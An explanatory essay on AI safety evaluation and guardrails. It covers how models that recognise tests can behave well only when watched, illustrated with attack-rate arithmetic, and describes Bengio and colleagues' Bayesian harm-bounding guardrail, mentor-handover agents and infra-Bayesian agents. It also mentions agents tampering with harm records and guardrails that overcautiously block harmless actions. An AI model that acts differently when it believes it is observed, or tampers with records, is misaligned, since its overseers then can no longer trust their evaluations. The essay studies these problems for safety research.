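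Part of the problem is that users will give an AI system tasks that its testers did not choose. A test of 30,000 office tasks shows little about how an agent will behave if somebody connects it to a power station. Engineers have the same problem with cars and aircraft, and they can reduce it by drawing test cases from records of real use.

A newer difficulty is that a model, unlike a pump under inspection, can recognise a test from clues that the situation is artificial and act differently. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has really improved.

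Suppose a new version of a model attacks outside systems less often in a cybersecurity test than the old version, but more often generates text saying that it is being tested. The new version may be less likely to attack in general, or it may be better at detecting tests and behave well when it detects one. The attack rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

For example, the old version might attack in 10% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and in 1% when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, its measured attack rate is 6.4%. If the new version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured rate is 1.9%. The rate in real use would still be 10%, even though the developer would appear to have removed most of the danger.

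Testers could tell the model that its target is real. If it then attacked less often, it had probably been attacking partly because it thought nothing was at stake. But if the rate stayed the same, the testers would not know whether the model had disbelieved them or had believed them and attacked just as often.

Recognition also reduces the number of runs that count. If a model recognises 90% of 30,000 clean runs as tests, only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks a situation is real. They support a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. To make this correction, testers need to know which runs the model recognised. They can count the runs in which it mentions being tested, but it may recognise others without mentioning it.

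The effect on the worst-case bound is more serious. Suppose B's engineers assign a tenth of their 1% doubt to the possibility that B behaves perfectly in tests and causes harm on every real run. No number of clean test runs lowers that probability, so the worst-case average stays at 1 in 1,000 or more, ten times the limit. For B to pass on this basis, the engineers would have to be at least 99.99% sure that it does not behave this way. That confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as an understanding of how B works inside or a record of closely watched real use.

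Some safeguards do not depend on how a model interprets its situation. Touzet and colleagues found that five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, each combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, because present models are too opaque for such guarantees. Until such systems exist, developers can apply part of this approach to the equipment around a model. If a separate program holds every outgoing message until a person approves it, and the model cannot alter that program, the program works the same way whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. Engineers can test the program's components and calculate how often it will fail, as they do for an aircraft. The calculation would not cover the person who approves the messages, whom a capable model might persuade.

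## How much usefulness caution costs

If a person has to approve everything an AI agent sends, the agent saves little time. A guardrail could instead estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it and block the action if the risk is above a limit. A guardrail that blocks every action prevents all harm but makes the agent useless, so a developer needs to know how much useful work a cautious guardrail would block. Researchers have measured this mostly in very small simulated problems.

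### A guardrail with a proof

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, revised 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one with the true theory may be outvoted. If they instead adopt the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, their estimate will be at least as high as the true probability.

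In practice, theories are not equally credible, so the guardrail gives each one a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then bases its decisions on the worst-case theory among those with enough weight. The guardrail could drop the true theory if unlucky observations lower that theory's weight too much. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this.

Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's weight, so that W rises when the true theory loses credibility. For an observation z, let p(z) be the probability the true theory gave it, and m(z) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories gave it. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's weight by p(z)/m(z), and so multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the average of this factor is

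Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

W therefore never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting price at some point, someone could buy it, sell it if it got there, and expect a profit. No one can expect a profit from a price that never rises on average, so the chance is at most 5%. In general, for any small probability δ,

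P(the true theory's weight ever falls below δ × its starting weight) ≤ δ

This covers the whole future and holds even if each observation depends on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

To decide which theories to keep, the guardrail ranks them from heaviest to lightest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The combined weight is never more than 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a weight of at least α. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

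true harm probability of an action ≤ highest harm probability under any kept theory

The guardrail blocks an action if any kept theory puts its harm probability above the limit.

Suppose System B's engineers want at most a 5% chance of dropping the rival theory if it is true. The theory's starting weight is 1%, so the cut, α, has to be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 5×10⁻⁴. The guardrail then blocks B until about 750 clean test runs have pushed the theory's weight below α. If the rival theory is true, B has about a 5% chance of completing those runs without harm, which matches the chance of error the engineers accepted. Caution sacrifices little usefulness here, because B's developer plans a million runs. The theorem also gives a regulator a reason for choosing a particular cut, although somebody still has to supply the 1% starting weight.

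Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough observations, the guardrail needs to check only one theory, the one with the highest weight times harm probability. Bengio and colleagues don't show how many observations are enough, and they consider the assumption of independence unrealistic.

### Ten actions that can explode

The idea was tested on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. The reward for an action is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally likely.

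If a reward exceeds a threshold, the agent dies and the episode ends, so the actions with the highest rewards are the most dangerous. This setup imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode also ends if the guardrail blocks all ten actions. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, under several limits on the harm probability per step.

| Harm probability that the guardrail compares with the limit | What happened |
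|---|---|
| Highest among the theories kept at cut α | Low α: blocked almost everything. High α: blocked little, and the agent often died. Middling α: similar to the weighted average |
| Under the theory with the highest weight × harm probability | Blocked about as much as a low α |
| Weighted average over all theories | No deaths under strict limits, frequent deaths under looser ones |
| Under the true theory, which only the experimenters knew | Almost no deaths under strict limits, many under a limit of 0.1 |

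Many agents died under the 0.1 limit even when the guardrail used the true probability of death, because 25 actions with a 10% chance of death each give a 93% chance of dying during the episode. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 10%, the per-step limit would have to be about 0.4%.

The intermediate settings of α, which allowed the agent to do useful work, had no guarantee. Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence in keeping the true one requires α to be below about 5×10⁻⁵. Above 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee at all. At the settings it does cover, the guardrail blocked almost every action.

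Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose at random and nothing blocked it, and checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

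On this evidence, planning for the worst theory has no clear advantage over using the average. But the experiment favoured the average, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent started with, so the agent's initial beliefs were as good as they could be without knowing the answer. People usually recommend planning for the worst theory when they don't trust an agent's initial beliefs, and this experiment didn't test that case.

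### What the guarantee needs

The theorem applies only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong otherwise with a reasoner who watches a fair coin being tossed but considers only two theories, for example that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. The reasoner will swing forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

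*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text, makes this its central criticism. It argues that checking whether any of the guardrail's theories is accurate and detailed enough to predict harm amounts to solving the original safety problem. It adds that the guarantee has no approximate version if the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues make an observation that qualifies the second point: with independent observations, the weight will concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" means best at predicting those observations, and a theory can predict a system's ordinary behaviour almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about rare disasters. The criticism therefore still holds for rare disasters, which are the cases that matter most.

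To choose α, the guardrail's designer also has to know a minimum for the true theory's starting weight. Bengio's earlier post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggested halving a theory's starting weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the true theory takes 100 bits, which would be very short for a theory of the world, its starting weight is about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be even smaller.

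A cutoff that low admits many pessimistic theories. For example, a theory might make the same predictions as the true one, except that an action nobody has tried will be disastrous. If describing that exception takes fewer than 100 bits, the guardrail will keep the pessimistic theory even after the evidence has made the true one almost certain. Only trying the action would provide evidence against the pessimistic theory, and the guardrail blocks that action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and note that some simple theories may lead the guardrail to reject harmless actions however much data it has.

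Keeping theories that the data cannot distinguish also has a benefit. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. Their predictions match until an agent tampers with the records. A guardrail with a low enough α will probably keep both theories until then, so it could block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

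The third requirement is computing power. With 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every weight exactly. For a realistic set, Bengio and colleagues hope to train a neural network to estimate the weights, but they expect that working out which theories belong in the kept set will be much harder. An agent might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Other open problems are turning a rule written in ordinary language into a harm probability and using partial theories when complete ones are too large. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic that more computing power would make such estimates more accurate, even without unlimited data. In a forum post with the same title as the paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a co-author described the paper as "maths plus some toy experiments"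 and agreed that building the reasoner it assumes is the hard part.

### Guardrails since 2024

Bengio's group has since made the guardrail part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version of the guardrail that raises a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold, or if an action could plausibly cause harm under any reasonable interpretation of the safety rules. The second condition applies the worst-case idea to the meaning of the rules as well as to facts about the world.

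A later version relies on a single prediction. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would train a model to approximate the average of all theories' predictions, weighted by how well the evidence supports each theory. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with giving no answer. This is closer to limiting the average prediction of harm than to limiting the worst theory's prediction. Because the guardrail counts the harm that could follow from staying silent, it avoids blocking every option merely because all of them are risky.

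The safety theorem in that paper concerns a different danger, that training will produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It measures safety by what the evidence implies, not by the unknown truth, and it doesn't settle whether the evidence is good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. The system also needs an essential component that separates facts from people's claims. The paper specifies what this component must do but doesn't give an algorithm for it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026.

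A guardrail can make an agent less useful even when its predictions are perfectly accurate. In the experiment with ten actions, the guardrail that had access to the truth still had to forbid actions with high rewards when the limit was strict. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded in Montreal to develop Scientist AI, announced the 2026 result by saying that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the predictor, but it doesn't cover the usefulness of the agent being guarded.

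Guardrails designed for today's agents use simpler methods. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that checks each step a language-model agent proposes, then passes, holds or blocks it. A single trained model scores both the step's immediate danger and the danger building up over the whole task, since a harmless-looking step can contribute to a harmful plan. The guardrail doesn't keep a set of rival theories, so the theorem about the true theory's weight doesn't apply to it.

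*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines which rules a guardrail can enforce and how much each one reduces usefulness. Its examples include never emailing private information to an unapproved address and never sending one recipient more than a fixed sum in a day. A program can check the daily total by adding up payments, without a theory of how the world works. Recognising private information is harder, and the paper's guarantees depend on the test the guardrail uses to recognise it, so they don't cover safety in general.

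### Handing over to a mentor

A cautious agent could ask for help instead of giving up. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything unfamiliar. Whenever its best plan looks too risky, a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI system, takes over until the agent regains confidence. The mentor also occasionally takes over at random so that the agent can learn from its actions.

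Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, except on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. They also prove that, when acting on its own, it will not be the first to do something that is simple to describe. For example, if none of its mentors would ever switch off a monitor, the agent shouldn't either. Having mentors addresses the overcaution that Bengio and colleagues worried about, because a mentor can show the agent that an action is safe even though it looks dangerous.

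This caution takes up the mentor's time. Under the schedule in the proof, an agent that looks about ten steps ahead would still spend about a fifth of its time under the mentor's control after a million steps, just for learning. After a billion steps, the share would be about 3%. The proof also assumes that the agent's set of possible worlds includes the real one, and it describes an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly. A related design, which imitates a trusted person and asks for help when unsure, has a similar problem, since researchers did not yet have the tools to test it, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024).

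### Planning for the worst world

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over uncertainties for which it has reasonable probabilities. For the rest, it keeps a set of models and picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. When it learns something, it keeps a record of how well its plan would have done had events gone differently. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan, which is difficult under simpler worst-case rules.

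Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with ordinary Bayesian agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first checked that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when it has only one model to consider.

In one task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out can change at every step, perhaps because of an opponent. The first machine pays 30% to 70% of the time and the second 40% to 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per step. At worst, it earns 0.3 less per step than it could have, while an agent that always picks the first could earn 0.5 less. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge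 that a Bayesian who treated all pairs within the ranges as equally likely would also pick the second machine. This task therefore does little to separate the two approaches.

Another task was Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and filled a box accordingly. The agent chose the best policy at every level of prediction accuracy. But it knew all the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the task does not show how much caution reduces usefulness.

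In the most informative task, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which is which. In a risky world, playing the better machine also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one. Regret is how much less an agent can expect to earn than one that knows the true world.

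| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right expectations and far better than one with the wrong ones. The figures imply that each run has 100 choices and that each pull of the trapped machine has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. At that rate, 100 pulls would have a 63% chance of causing one, so the figures are consistent with a misinformed agent that keeps pulling the trapped machine until the first catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues also tried Bayesian agents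 that explore more, using Thompson sampling. With the wrong expectations, these had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up more than half of what it could have earned. Its typical loss is 39.6, out of the 70 a perfectly informed agent would expect from a run. An agent would lose that much by picking the worse machine 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent's median regret of 0.4 slightly understates its losses, because the median doesn't reflect the 1% of worlds that are risky. If it lost about 600 in each of those, its average loss would rise by about 6, and the infra-Bayesian agent's average loss would still be several times higher.

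The cautious agent also learns little about whether its caution is necessary, because it rarely pulls the better machine and so gets almost no evidence that the machine is safe. Similarly, the guardrail gets no evidence about an action it blocks. People could provide the agent with evidence through outside tests or a mentor. Otherwise, its caution makes it less useful in every run.

These results come from tiny problems with a handful of models and no long-term planning, and Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work. The results also depend on the choice of baseline. The Bayesian agent that did so badly gave risky worlds a 1% probability when the true share was 99%. Pulling the better machine gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent maximising its expected reward on each pull would avoid that machine if it gave risky worlds a probability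 above 4%. An agent that was unsure and started at 50% would therefore also have been cautious, without planning for the worst case, and could have become bolder if outside evidence brought the probability below 4%.
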